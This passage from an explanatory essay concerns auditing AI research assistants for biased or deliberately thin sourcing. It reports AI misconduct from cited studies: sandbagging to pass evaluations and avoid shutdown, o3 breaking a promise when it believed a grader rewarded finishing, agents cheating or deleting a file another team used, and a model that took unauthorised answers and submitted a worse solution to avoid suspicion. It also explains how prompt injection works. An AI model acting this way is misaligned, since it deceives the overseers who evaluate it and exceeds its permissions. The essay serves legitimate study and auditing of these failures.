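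One of the falsehoods was about a petition against Taiwan's president. ChatGPT noted that the reported numbers seemed to come from Chinese state media. When NewsGuard asked about the petition in Mandarin, Copilot cited one of 13 fake news sites in a network reportedly controlled by the Chinese government. An assistant that checks where a number came from can avoid being misled even when false pages dominate its results.

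### Instructions hidden in a page

The most covert method is to add text to a page aimed at the model rather than human readers, such as an order to recommend a certain product. Security researchers call this prompt injection. It can work because the model receives the user's request and the page's contents as one stream of text, and may follow a third party's instruction as if it came from the user.

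Li and colleagues left prompt injection out of their marketplaces because it is a different problem. An agent that treats everything on a page as information, never as instructions, would resist prompt injection perfectly but could still buy the sponsored laptop. The sponsored slot contains no instructions and nothing false for a security filter to catch.

### Why manipulation needs a weakness

In the marketplace experiments, the seller's interests determined which wrong product the agents bought. Agents also failed in 21% of control runs, but they bought one of the six favoured products in only 1.3% of them. When the site promoted those six, agents bought one of them in 62.8% of runs.

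The agents' weaknesses determined whether the promotion worked. In the steered general store, GPT-5.6 Sol bought the best product in 52% of runs at low reasoning effort and 90% at high effort, although the site's tactics were the same. On the large catalogue, removing the tactics raised its success rate from 0% to 90%, and adding the new scaffold while keeping the tactics raised it to 80%. Either change alone would have prevented most of the failures. The two gains add up to far more than 100 points, so it makes no sense to assign part of the failure to the seller and the rest to the agent.

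An agent can resist promotion and still be bad at shopping. GPT-5.6 Luna, the smallest model in its family, bought a promoted product in only 13% of runs, but it never bought the best one.

Stopping after a few acceptable options is a reasonable way to save time if nobody has arranged which options come first. An agent could learn this habit in training on neutral websites, where it would rarely reduce the agent's reward. But once sellers know that agents stop on page 1, they have a reason to pay for a place there, and the habit starts to cost users money.

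## Could an AI hold back its research on purpose, and how would that differ from inability?

An agent that stops on the first page of a marketplace probably just has a bad habit. But it could also stop there because a quick answer serves a goal other than the user's. That would be sandbagging, which means underperforming on purpose. Researchers mostly worry about sandbagging in safety tests, because a company might release a dangerous model with too few safeguards if the model hid what it could do. In principle, an assistant could also sandbag outside those tests, such as when a user asks about heat pumps.

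For the homeowner's three sales pages to count as sandbagging, all of this would have to be true:

- The assistant could have found better evidence, such as the field study of installed pumps.
- It registered in some form that it could.
- It stopped because stopping served another end.

An assistant doesn't need to be conscious to register that another search would help. It might write this in its reasoning, or its internal activity might track it and affect whether it searches. An assistant that can't tell when it has enough evidence isn't sandbagging, however early it stops.

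### What stopping early could achieve

One possible reason for an AI to hold back is to save effort. A language model doesn't get tired, but if training penalized each search, the model may have learned to skip searches when it expects nobody to notice.

Another is approval from a grader, meaning whatever scores the model's work. If the assistant expects a grader to accept any three links, it has no more approval to gain by reading further.

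The assistant might also hold back to protect a goal of its own. It probably would have no reason to do this when asked about heat pumps, but it might when asked to research ways of detecting deception in AI models, because a thorough answer could lead people to retrain the assistant.

These explanations predict different things about when the research should improve.

| Why the assistant stops early | What should make its research deeper |
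|---|---|
| It can't do better | More ability, or better tools |
| Habit from training | A clear request for more |
| Saving effort | Cheaper searches, or having to redo thin work |
| Seeking a grader's approval | A belief that the grader checks the sources |
| Protecting a goal | A question that doesn't affect the goal |

In practice, the predictions overlap. A clear request might work both on an assistant that saves effort and on one with a bad habit. A system might also seek approval only to avoid retraining and so protect another goal.

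### Recovering the missing work

Elicitation means trying to get a model's best performance by changing the prompt or training it further. Success shows that the model had the ability, but not whether it had failed to use it out of habit or on purpose (sandbagging).

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) tested whether experts could identify models that underperform. One team prepared five versions of a Llama model and trained two of them to do badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three performed normally but had distracting habits, such as overusing double negatives. Each sandbagging model had to score at least 10 percentage points higher with the password on at least one test, which proved that it had the ability.

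A second team, which didn't know the password, had 160 person-hours to find the sandbaggers without training the models. It classified only one of the five correctly, missing one sandbagger and accusing all three innocent models. With another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models, it found the sandbagger it had missed but still got only two of the five right. Tossing a coin for each model would get two and a half right on average. At least two of the team's three errors must have been false accusations, because by then it could have been wrong about only one sandbagger.

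Prompting did not reliably recover the sandbagging models' hidden performance. Training on a single correct demonstration did so for every sandbagging model, but it sometimes also improved models that weren't sandbagging. Improvement after training is therefore weak evidence that a model had been underperforming on purpose.

The game covered only benchmark questions with clear right answers. The first team trained the sandbagging models directly to underperform, so the models weren't doing it to achieve a goal. Taylor and colleagues warn that models like these may be easier to restore to full performance than ones that underperform for reasons of their own.

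### Changing what is at stake

If an AI's research depth changes when only the stakes have changed, inability can't explain the difference. Suppose an auditor asks an assistant the heat-pump question 100 times with a note that an engineer will check every source, and 100 times with a note that nobody will. If the assistant opens independent pages in 80 of the first 100 runs and 30 of the second 100, it could have opened them far more often in the second set than it did.

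But the note about the engineer also suggests that the user cares about accuracy, so an honest assistant might reasonably work harder. A better experiment would separate what the grader rewards from what the user or developer wants.

Researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI have run such an experiment, though on other tasks. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) defines reward-seeking as representing a grader and acting on beliefs about what it rewards. In one example, a user asked for a random odd number. The prompt also contained a stray block of data describing a grader that rewarded even numbers, and the model answered 4.

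They avoided stating the grader's preferences in the prompt for their main measurements, because capable models may recognise this as a test. Instead, they trained two copies of the same model on invented articles, papers and textbooks. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded a behaviour and another party, such as the user or OpenAI's leadership, preferred the opposite. The other copy's documents reversed the two. The researchers then measured

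grader gap = (rate of the behaviour when the grader rewards it) − (rate when the other party prefers it)

A model that ignores graders should have a gap of zero or less. A large positive gap means the model tends to side with the grader.

They applied this to snapshots of OpenAI's o3 from a training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, but it couldn't finish the task without that tool. The results appear in the team's full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026):

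| Snapshot of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task | Broke it when it believed the grader rewarded honesty | Grader gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late snapshot could keep its promise, and almost always did when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. On coding style, which raised no ethical issue, the average gap also tended to grow during training, while preferences between the other parties changed much less.

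The researchers checked the measure on a version of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b that others had trained to cheat on tests. That version's average gap on one coding-style feature was 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model, which suggests that the measure detects a real tendency.

The percentages in the table don't show how often o3 would break promises in ordinary use. The early snapshot broke its promise much less often after either set of documents than before, probably because both drew attention to honesty. The models were also unfinished, and OpenAI's usual safety training might have changed the result.

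The experiment can't distinguish an AI that seeks approval for its own sake from one that seeks it to protect another goal. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that researchers who focus only on reward may also miss similar motives that are just as plausible.

The same method could test research depth. One copy of a model would learn that graders check whether sources are independent while users want speed, and the other would learn the reverse. Højmark and colleagues tested only coding and honesty, so their results don't show whether reward-seeking makes research shallower.

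### Scoring worse than a guess

An assistant can also reveal knowledge by being wrong too often. Suppose an auditor asks an assistant to pick the better source in each of 100 pairs. An assistant that can't tell them apart should be right about 50 times, with a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 5. A score of 30 is four standard deviations below chance. Guessing would produce a score that low about once in 25,000 tests, so something connected with quality must be affecting the assistant's choices.

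Psychologists use this reasoning to detect people who fake memory problems. It works less well for sources, because a model can be consistently wrong without deliberately avoiding the right answer. For example, the typical model Song and colleagues tested usually picked the worse of two items when it came from a site the model preferred and the better one came from a site it tended to avoid. An auditor would therefore have to make sure that the better sources didn't tend to have names the model favours less.

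Some models that underperform don't score below chance. In *Below-Chance Blindness* (April 2026), Cacioli told three small models, Llama-3-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Phi-3.5-mini, to "deliberately underperform" on exam questions in four subjects. Each question had ten options, so guessing would be right 10% of the time. None of the 12 combinations of model and subject scored significantly below chance, and the lowest score was 15.6%.

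Qwen and Phi mostly ignored the instruction to do badly. They gave the same answer as before on 61% to 89% of the questions, depending on the subject. Llama followed the instruction, but mainly by favouring certain positions in the list of options. It chose E or F 58% of the time, wherever the correct answer was. On physics questions whose correct answer was E, the instruction raised its accuracy by 33 percentage points.

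In a follow-up, *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026), Cacioli shifted the order of the options to check whether the exam happened to have tempting wrong answers at E and F. Llama chose E 51% of the time with the original order and 50% with the new one. With the new order, it was right 72% of the time when the correct answer was at E and 4% when it was at A. The main test planned in advance was inconclusive because Llama gave the same letter both times on only 37% of the questions, below the threshold of 50%, so the evidence that it prefers certain positions comes from its answers as a whole.

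Qwen and Phi could avoid correct answers. When Cacioli asked them for the option least likely to be correct, their scores fell to as low as 2.4% and 3.0%, respectively. They apparently didn't treat "underperform" as an instruction to find the right answer and avoid it.

A score far below chance can therefore be strong evidence of avoidance, once the auditor has ruled out other preferences. But an ordinary score is weak evidence of honesty, because scores below chance are rare even among people who fake their symptoms. In web research, a model might do the equivalent of always answering E by stopping after three pages whatever the question, which would look just like a habit. Cacioli's models were small and were following an instruction, so a larger model with a motive of its own might behave differently.

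### Comparing two explanations mathematically

If an auditor can state exactly how a sandbagger and an incompetent system would each behave, statistics can show which explanation fits the record better. *Sandbagging in a Simple Survival Bandit Problem* (Dyer, Jarne Ornia and colleagues, 2025) shows how to do this for an imaginary agent in a safety evaluation. In a bandit problem, an agent repeatedly chooses between options with random payoffs.

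Their agent takes 50 tests and has five possible actions. Its favourite action is also the most dangerous and scores 78.4 points for danger on average, while its mildest scores 2.4. The agent wants high scores, but if its running total reaches a limit, the evaluators shut it down. If it stays below the limit, it can do as it likes for a further T′ rounds. The value of a strategy is

(expected reward during the tests) + (probability of passing) × T′ × 78.4

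As T′ grows, the second part outweighs the first, and the agent does best by choosing milder actions during the tests. An incompetent agent always takes the mildest action because it can't do anything more dangerous.

The test calculates the probability of the observed scores under each explanation and divides one by the other. For example, the agent's favourite action scores 90 points 75% of the time, and its mildest does so 1% of the time. If a sandbagger would use its favourite action in a given round and an incompetent agent would use its mildest, the sandbagger is 75 times as likely to score 90 in that round.

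In simulations, the test distinguished sandbagging from inability almost perfectly when the limit was 500 points, because a sandbagger could get some high scores and still stay within the limit. The test was almost useless when the limit was 100 points and 100 free rounds were still to come, because a sandbagger then has to behave very much like an agent that can't do better.

These results depend on knowing the agent's options, payoffs and strategy, which nobody knows for a real assistant. An auditor of the heat-pump answer would first have to decide how an assistant saving effort would behave differently from one that couldn't research well. If both would open the same three pages, the auditor couldn't tell them apart with any calculation based on those pages.

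### What current systems have done

There is good evidence that current agents cheat. The security company Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, measures how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks in 25 scenarios. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reported rates of 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic had the seven lowest rates.

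Cheating here includes tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a forbidden boundary. For instance, an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using. Cheating differs from sandbagging because a cheating agent is usually trying to make its performance look better. An agent can also cheat without having beliefs about a grader, because it may have learned a shortcut that worked in training.

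Asking an agent whether it behaved properly doesn't establish whether it did. In cybersecurity tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, all five models cheated without being prompted to. When asked afterwards, they called it wrong less than half the time, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. A homeowner who asks an assistant "was that your best effort?" therefore can't rely heavily on the answer.

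The closest case to deliberate underperformance involves Anthropic's Claude Mythos. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that the model gained unauthorised access to a task's correct answers, then submitted a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". The model could have done better, recognised this and held back for a reason. But it did so to hide that it had the answers, rather than to save itself work or conceal a skill.

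None of these cases concerns research depth, and none includes an assistant that deliberately stopped searching when it knew it could find better evidence for a user. The studies weren't designed to look for this behavior, so they don't show that it never happens.

Outsiders also have limited ways to rule out hidden motives. In October 2026, the independent evaluator METR published a review of Anthropic's claim that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. But it called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and wasn't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Deliberately thin research on heat pumps would do far less harm than a catastrophe, but it doesn't require exceptional capabilities, so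 METR's main reason for reassurance doesn't apply to it.

### Role-play, ambiguity and pressure to finish

Some researchers think the field is too quick to attribute human motives to models. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that many studies of deception, self-preservation and similar behaviour fail to rule out simpler explanations. For example, a model may be playing a role that the scenario suggests, following an ambiguous instruction, or applying a learned rule such as "finish the task".

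Schlatter and colleagues found that models sabotaged a mechanism for shutting them down, even when the prompt told them to allow it. Rajamanoharan and Nanda then found that much of this behaviour, which had looked like self-preservation, came from unclear instructions and incentives to complete the task.

Measured rates of misalignment can also depend on the scoring method. When Gupta and colleagues rescored the same model answers with different AI judges and cutoffs, the share counted as misaligned ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%. Cheating rates may vary in the same way if an AI judge determines what counts as cheating. The UK institute used an AI judge, but checked it against known examples and warned that it might miss some cases.

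Gupta and colleagues distinguish between evidence that a behaviour occurs, evidence of its consequences and evidence of its cause. A claim about motives needs evidence of the cause, which requires changing the suspected cause and testing other explanations. They accept that evidence that the behaviour occurs can be enough to justify precautions, such as closer monitoring.

By this standard, Gray Swan's figures are evidence of behaviour. Højmark and colleagues go further, because they changed what the model believed about the grader and its behaviour changed to match. The early and late snapshots received the same kind of training documents, but the late one responded far more strongly, so role-playing the kind of AI described in those documents doesn't alone explain the difference.

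*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026), a study from the security company Dreadnode, shows how much cheating unclear rules might explain. It tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions. The rate of cheating fell from 33.0% with the original instructions to 8.5% when the prompt listed the forbidden actions and warned that cheating meant automatic failure. Many models could evidently have followed the rules all along, but either hadn't known them or hadn't given them enough weight. Unclear rules can't explain the remaining 8.5%. A stricter prompt seemed to increase cheating in four models, but each model attempted each task only once per prompt, so these increases could be due to chance.

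Other experiments show that a model can exploit an ambiguity even though it understands what the user meant. Choi, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin (2025), in *Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes*, told models to keep as many objects, such as gold rings, as possible while complying with the user's requests. The user then asked for "some" of them. In 318 of 480 trials, Llama-3.1-70B handed over exactly one. When the researchers asked it separately whether such a user wanted one object or more than one, it always answered correctly.

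Misunderstanding therefore doesn't explain why the model handed over only one ring. In one written explanation, the model noted that "some" was ambiguous and said it chose the smallest number to keep the rest. Such explanations may not reflect what produced the answer, but this one fits the model's behaviour. Gemini 2.0 Flash also exploited the loophole, but not every capable model did. The Qwen models tended to hand over more than one object.

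However, the researchers supplied the motive. Their prompt told the model to keep as many objects as possible, so a critic could say that it was following its instructions. The models that exploited the loophole also handed over a single object whether they had 10 or 10,000, and the object's price made no difference. A system weighing its own interests against the user's would probably have handed over more when it would lose almost nothing by doing so.

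A similar conflict could affect the homeowner if a deployer tells the assistant to keep searches to a minimum and the homeowner asks it to "do some research". The assistant could run a single search while knowing that the homeowner expected more. Its motive would then come from the deployer's instruction. If an assistant did the same without that instruction, it would be much stronger evidence of a goal of its own, but Choi and colleagues didn't test that case.

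## Which tests can trace a biased choice of sources to its cause?

All five possible causes can produce the same transcript, so an auditor who wants to know why the homeowner got three sales pages has to change something and ask again. A counterfactual test changes one suspected cause and keeps everything else fixed. If the assistant then reads different sources, that cause made a difference.

The auditor should choose one outcome to count before the test begins, because answers vary so much between runs that, with enough outcomes to pick from, one will seem to be affected by any change. For the homeowner's question, a good choice is "seller-only reading", meaning a run in which the assistant opens only sellers' pages.

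A sensible order is to repeat the question first, to see how much the answers vary by chance, and then to change the system prompt, the index, the source labels, any steering by sellers, the budget and finally the incentive. The incentive comes last because a hidden motive is worth considering only once simpler explanations have failed.

### Repeat the question

Busch-Geertsema, Selby and Vollmer (2026), in *Ask Again*, put 200 questions that call for a list to the public versions of ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity. They asked each question 50 times from Germany and 50 times from the United States. Two answers to the same question from the same engine listed different items first 32% of the time. So if the homeowner's assistant recommends one pump before a change to its system prompt and the other pump afterwards, the change may not have caused the difference.

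An auditor needs more repeat runs when an engine's two most common first items appear at similar rates. Eight runs almost always identified the most common first item when it led the second by at least 40 percentage points. When the lead was 10 points or less, eight runs identified it only about half the time, and 25 runs about 60% of the time.

The same is true of seller-only reading. Suppose its rate falls from 70% to 30% after a change. With 10 runs before and 10 after, the standard error of the difference is √(0.7 × 0.3/10 + 0.3 × 0.7/10), or about 20 points, so the 40-point fall is borderline evidence of a real difference. With 100 runs before and 100 after, the standard error is about 6.5 points, and chance is no longer a plausible explanation for the fall.

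The cited sources also vary between runs of the same query. *Quantifying Uncertainty in AI Visibility* (2026) measured the overlap between the websites that an engine cites in two such runs, on a scale from 0 to 1. It was about 0.30 for Gemini, 0.40 for OpenAI's SearchGPT and 0.50 for Perplexity. An auditor who changes Gemini's instructions and finds an overlap of 0.30 between the old and new citations therefore has no evidence that the change affected which sources Gemini cites.

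Busch-Geertsema and colleagues have a simple way to subtract this background variation. To compare two engines, A and B, they calculate

penalty = ½ × (similarity among A's runs + similarity among B's runs) − similarity between A's runs and B's runs

A penalty of zero means that switching engines changes the answer no more than asking the same engine again does. The average penalty was 0.18 on a 0-to-1 scale for ranked lists, and it was more than twice as large for the most open-ended questions as for the most clear-cut ones. The same formula works for any other change to the assistant if A is the assistant before the change and B is the assistant after it.

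Repeating a test can also help locate the source of the variation. *TaxoBench* (2026) ran 12 models three times on fixed sets of documents, and the standard deviation of one of its main scores was at most 0.43 percentage points. Scores varied more when agents did their own searching. But fixed inputs don't always make a model consistent. In *Evaluating LLM Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability* (2026), agents running three commercial models analysed identical simulated data, and two runs reached different conclusions 12% to 20% of the time, depending on the model.

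If independent tests turn up in some runs, the assistant can find them, but if it reads only sellers' pages in every run, all five causes are still possible.

### Change what the assistant receives

To test whether the deployer's instructions caused the bias, the auditor deletes the suspected sentence from the system prompt and leaves the rest alone. If the AI then reads only sellers' pages clearly less often, the sentence was a cause. Deleting the whole prompt is a rougher test, because the prompt may also contain instructions about when to search or how many links to give.

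Adding a new instruction, such as "use independent sources", doesn't test whether the existing system prompt caused the bias. In July 2025, xAI gave Grok a new instruction and stopped a behaviour that nothing in the system prompt seems to have requested.

Outsiders can't edit a product's system prompt, but they can often reach the same model through its API, an interface for other companies' software. Chen and Koudas collected their answers about home internet this way, with no system prompt. If an assistant still reads only sellers' pages without a system prompt, then a deployer's prompt isn't necessary to produce that behavior. But better research through the API doesn't prove that the product's prompt was at fault, because the API may use a different model or search service from the product.

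To test whether the search engine causes the bias, the auditor can replace its live results with a saved set of pages, half of them independent tests. If runs in which the model reads only sellers' pages nearly disappear, the live results caused most of them. If the model still opens only sellers' pages, the problem is in how it selects pages. The auditor should shuffle the pages between runs, since Chen and Koudas found that the order of the sources alone changes a model's choices.

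This test can hide a fault in the assistant's queries. An assistant that searches only for "pump A vs pump B" would normally miss the field study, but in this test it receives the study among the saved pages. Running the assistant's own queries on another search engine would show whether a better index is enough to find the study.

Swapping source labels, as in the AllSides experiment, tests for a latent source preference. If the assistant's choices change with the labels, that preference is a cause of the bias. Chen and Koudas swapped brand names and found that the names changed how ChatGPT's model ranked products with identical facts. The swap works best between pages of the same kind, because a brochure under a university's name still reads like a brochure.

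To test for third-party manipulation, the auditor needs a matched control: copies of the same pages without the suspected influence, such as a hidden instruction, a sponsored slot or a paid "best heat pumps" list. Li and colleagues' simulated marketplaces had a control like this for every task. If the promoted seller loses its advantage in the control, that points to manipulation. But if the assistant still reads as many sales pages, only from other makers, the promotion explains which sellers' pages it reads and not why it reads only sellers' pages.

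On the open web, a seller may have written its page to match the assistant's likely queries, so that the page ranks high before the assistant sees it. Editing the page's text doesn't change its rank in the saved results, so the auditor has to change its position as well.

### Change the budget and the incentive

Raising the cap on searches, time or text tests whether it caused the thin research. If the assistant finds independent tests with ten searches but not with one, the cap was the cause. If it is allowed ten searches and still uses only one, something else made it stop.

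The auditor can then ask the AI directly for independent tests and, if that fails, give it the field study. These two steps help distinguish a bad habit from an inability to find evidence or to judge it.

A budget test must change only the budget. Comparing ChatGPT's free "Think" mode with the paid "Thinking" mode doesn't meet this condition, because the two modes also search largely different collections of pages.

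In the incentive test, the auditor changes what the assistant stands to gain while keeping the user's wishes the same. The auditor then looks for deeper research when the assistant believes that a grader checks its sources. Højmark and colleagues' method of training two copies of a model on opposite beliefs is better for this than a note in the prompt, because the note may also hint at what the user wants.

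A model whose choice of sources doesn't change when an auditor changes an incentive may still have hidden motives, because the auditor may have changed the wrong incentive. If the model picks good sources over bad ones far less often than it would by chance, that would also be a warning sign.

Access to these tests is very uneven:

| Test | Who can run it on the product itself | What other people can do |
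|---|---|---|
| Repeat the question | Anyone | The same |
| Change the system prompt | Deployer, developer | Use the model through its API with their own prompt |
| Replace the index | Deployer, developer | Build an agent on the same model and give it saved pages |
| Swap source labels | Deployer, developer | Swap the names in the saved pages |
| Remove steering | Deployer and developer, or a website's owner for its own pages | Edit the saved pages |
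| Raise the budget | Deployer, developer | Set higher limits in their own agent |
| Change the incentive | Developer | Add a note to the prompt, or train a model whose weights are public |

An agent built by an outsider may use a different scaffold from the product's, so its faults are better evidence about the model than about the product.

### What an agent read and what it could have read

The index test shows whether an assistant reads only sellers' pages when it has alternatives. *Search Shapes Conclusions* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measures bias more finely, by how far the evidence an agent opens leans away from all the evidence in its candidate pool.

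Each document in the pool has a score from −1 to 1 for the direction of its evidence. In their medical questions, the score is the probability that a study found a significant increase in some outcome, minus the probability that it found a significant decrease. The average over all N documents in the pool is

θ* = (Y₁ + Y₂ + … + Y_N) / N

where Y is a document's score. The average over only the documents that the agent opened is the "Opened Mean".

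Suppose ten pages discuss whether pump A is quieter than pump B. Four say it is (+1) and six say it isn't (−1), so the pool average is −0.2. If the assistant opens two of the pages that favour A and one that favours B, its Opened Mean is about +0.33. The assistant would probably recommend A even though most of the pool favours B, and all its citations could be accurate.

The pool average can be wrong about heat pumps if the pool itself is bad, for example if it contains only sellers' pages, and the method can't detect this. Xiao and colleagues also weight every document equally, though they note that an auditor could give better ones more weight.

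Scoring every document in a large pool takes a lot of work, so they estimate the pool average from the documents that the agent opened. Their method, CESS, starts with a rough prediction of each document's score, made before the search. When the agent opens a document, CESS compares the prediction with the actual score and uses the error to adjust the average prediction for the pool:

estimate = m̄ + (1/K) × Σ (Yₜ − mₜ) / (N × pₜ × sₜ)

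Here m̄ is the average prediction, K is the maximum number of search rounds, and Yₜ and mₜ are the actual and predicted scores of the document opened in round t. pₜ is the agent's probability of selecting that document, and sₜ is its probability of still searching by that round.

Dividing by the probabilities gives more weight to documents that the agent was unlikely to open. In a pool of ten, a document with a 40% chance of selection gets a weight of 1/(10 × 0.4) = 0.25, while a document with a 2% chance gets a weight of 5. If the agent had a 50% chance of searching for that long, both weights double. An agent that avoids opposing evidence will still occasionally open some, and the larger weights make these few documents represent the many it skips.

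Xiao and colleagues prove that the estimate is correct on average, even if the predictions are bad. The proof assumes that the software records the true probabilities and that the agent had some chance of opening every document and reaching every round. If the agent could never open some documents, the method gives a range instead of a single estimate. With 30% of the pool out of reach, the range is 0.6 wide on a scale from −1 to 1, often too wide to show which side the evidence favours.

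In a simulation, one condition listed supporting documents first and the other opposing documents. Between the two conditions, the Opened Means differed by 0.75 and the corrected estimates by 0.001.

The gains were smaller with real models, which opened only a few documents per question. A single document with a huge weight can distort such an estimate, so Xiao and colleagues moved the estimate roughly halfway back to the average prediction. They tested the adjusted estimate on 200 medical questions with two models, Qwen2.5-32B and OLMo3-7B, and on 36 disputed claims with a public research agent.

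| Test | Measure | Opened Mean | Prediction alone | CESS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical questions | Average error | 0.174 | 0.257 | 0.158 |
| Medical questions | Change when the document order reverses | 0.245 | 0 | 0.148 |
| Public agent | Average error | 0.573 | 0.240 | 0.229 |
| Public agent | Change when the document order reverses | 0.585 | 0 | 0.075 |

CESS cut the average error by 9% on the medical questions and by 60% for the public agent. But for the public agent, the prediction alone, which ignores everything the agent read, was almost as accurate as CESS. Most of the 60% therefore came from having a prediction for every document rather than from the correction for selection. Even with CESS, the estimate for the public agent fell in a different category (positive, neutral or negative) from the pool average 31% of the time, compared with 49% for the Opened Mean.

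An outside auditor would struggle to use CESS on ChatGPT because OpenAI doesn't publish the probability that the model opens each page. A deployer that runs its own search tool could record or estimate these probabilities. In another simulation, estimates based on visible features of the ranking worked about as well as the exact values.

### Why a corrected average can't measure the search policy

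An auditor might hope to compare the corrected averages of two searches to see how much a change in the search policy biased the agent's reading. A search policy here covers how the system ranks and selects documents and when it stops. Xiao and colleagues prove that this comparison can't work. If an estimate equals the pool average θ* in expectation under every policy, then for any two policies

expected difference = θ* − θ* = 0

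whatever the agent read under each of them.

Suppose the homeowner's assistant has an Opened Mean of +0.6 when the search lists pages favouring pump A first, and −0.4 when it lists pages favouring pump B first. The order changed the mean by one point. A perfect correction turns both figures into the pool average of −0.2, so an auditor who compared the corrected figures would wrongly conclude that the order had no effect.

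Measuring the effect of a policy requires changing it, which Xiao and colleagues did in 4,800 runs, again with 200 medical questions and the same two models. The agent selected the documents in half the runs, and the software picked them at random from the pool in the other half. The agent also either decided when to stop, which it did after about five rounds on average, or had to continue for ten. The researchers ran all four combinations three times for each question and model.

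If θ is the expected Opened Mean, with a first subscript of 1 when the agent selects and a second subscript of 1 when it decides when to stop, then

selection effect = θ₁₀ − θ₀₀

stopping effect = θ₀₁ − θ₀₀

interaction = θ₁₁ − θ₁₀ − θ₀₁ + θ₀₀

Xiao and colleagues report how repeatable the effects were, but not how large. Their measure is 1 if repeated runs agree perfectly about how the effect differs from question to question, and 0 if they don't agree at all. The selection effect scored 0.68 for both models, and the stopping effect scored 0.10.

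An agent's choice of documents therefore biased its evidence fairly consistently on a given question. The effect of stopping was mostly noise, or else it hardly differed between questions. Three runs per condition are therefore far too few to blame early stopping for a particular answer, though stopping could still matter as much as selection on average. By the usual formula for combining repeats, an auditor would need nearly 60 runs per condition to measure each question's stopping effect as reliably as these three measured its selection effect.

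The runs also fit the proof. When Xiao and colleagues calculated the selection effects from CESS estimates instead of Opened Means, the rank correlations with the directly measured effects were only 0.27 and 0.24.

To apply the design to the homeowner's question, the auditor could score each page 1 if a seller wrote it and 0 otherwise. Random selection for a fixed number of rounds would give the share of sellers' pages to expect from the pool alone. If the agent's share were higher, the excess would come from its decisions.

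### When two causes work together

Changing one cause at a time can mislead an auditor if the causes reinforce each other. Suppose a retailer's system prompt asks the assistant to favour sponsors, and its search index is skewed towards sellers' pages. The auditor tests all four combinations and finds these invented rates of seller-only reading:

| | Balanced index | Skewed index |
|---|---|---|
| No sponsor prompt | 10% | 30% |
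| Sponsor prompt | 20% | 70% |

The prompt alone adds 10 percentage points and the index alone adds 20, but together they add 60. The remaining 30 points are the interaction, which Xiao and colleagues' formula also gives: 70 − 20 − 30 + 10 = 30. This could happen if an assistant with only the sponsor prompt still opens an independent test when one is near the top of the results, and an assistant with only the skewed index still searches again, but an assistant with both does neither.

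The 30 points would disappear if the retailer fixed either the prompt or the index, so the data don't determine how to divide them between the two. An auditor who always makes the fixes in the same order may not notice this. Removing the prompt first cuts the rate from 70% to 30%, and then fixing the index cuts it to 10%, so the prompt seems responsible for 40 points and the index for 20. In the opposite order, the index seems responsible for 50 points and the prompt for 10.

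One convention is to split the interaction equally, which attributes 10 + 15 = 25 points to the prompt and 20 + 15 = 35 to the index. Averaging over the two orders gives the same figures, which game theorists call Shapley values. This split treats both causes alike, but it is not the only split that adds up to 60. Dividing the interaction in proportion to the separate effects gives 20 points to the prompt and 40 to the index.

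Even the size of the interaction depends on how one expects the causes to combine. The prompt alone doubles the rate and the index alone triples it. If these effects multiplied, the two together would produce a rate of 60%, and only 10 of the 70 points would need further explanation.

The four rates don't depend on any convention, so the auditor should report all of them. They show, for instance, that removing the prompt would cut seller-only reading from 70% to 30% while the index stays skewed. The retailer can act on this without knowing what share of the bias is due to the prompt.

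Establishing an interaction takes more runs than establishing a single effect, because chance affects all four rates. With 20 runs of each combination, the standard error of the 30-point interaction is about 18 points, and with 100 runs it is about 8. Testing every combination of the six changes would take 64 conditions, or 6,400 runs at 100 each. An auditor will usually test only combinations of causes that each have some effect alone, and could miss two that have an effect only together.

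### Products that change during the audit

A counterfactual test assumes that only the tested factor changes, but commercial assistants change constantly. Chen and Koudas divided 90 days of citations into two-week windows and examined why some pages of a website receive more citations than others. Within a window, 63% to 67% of that variation was repeatable. Between windows ten weeks apart, only 14% of the variation was shared for ChatGPT, 29% for Gemini and none for Perplexity. If an auditor tested the old system prompt in June and the new one in September, the citations would differ a lot regardless of the prompts.

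The solution is to alternate between the two versions on the same day. *Don't Measure Once* (2026) compared only runs at most 24 hours apart for this reason. Busch-Geertsema and colleagues collected all 50 runs of a question within minutes, and the time between runs was unrelated to how similar the answers were. Even a careful test applies only to the product as it was that day, and the company may have replaced the model by the time anyone reads the results.

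Lack of access is harder to overcome. Busch-Geertsema and colleagues couldn't tell whether the variation they measured came from the search, the model, or the companies sending requests to different versions of their systems. Two ChatGPT answers to the same question had an average similarity of 0.73, which rose only to 0.82 when both answers reported the same search query and cited the same websites. Most of the difference between 0.73 and a perfect match therefore comes from something outsiders can't observe.

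### Why the assistant's own explanation isn't enough

Asking the assistant why it chose its sources, or reading the reasoning that many models write before they answer, would be much easier. But this reasoning may leave out what influenced the model, and training can make such omissions more common.

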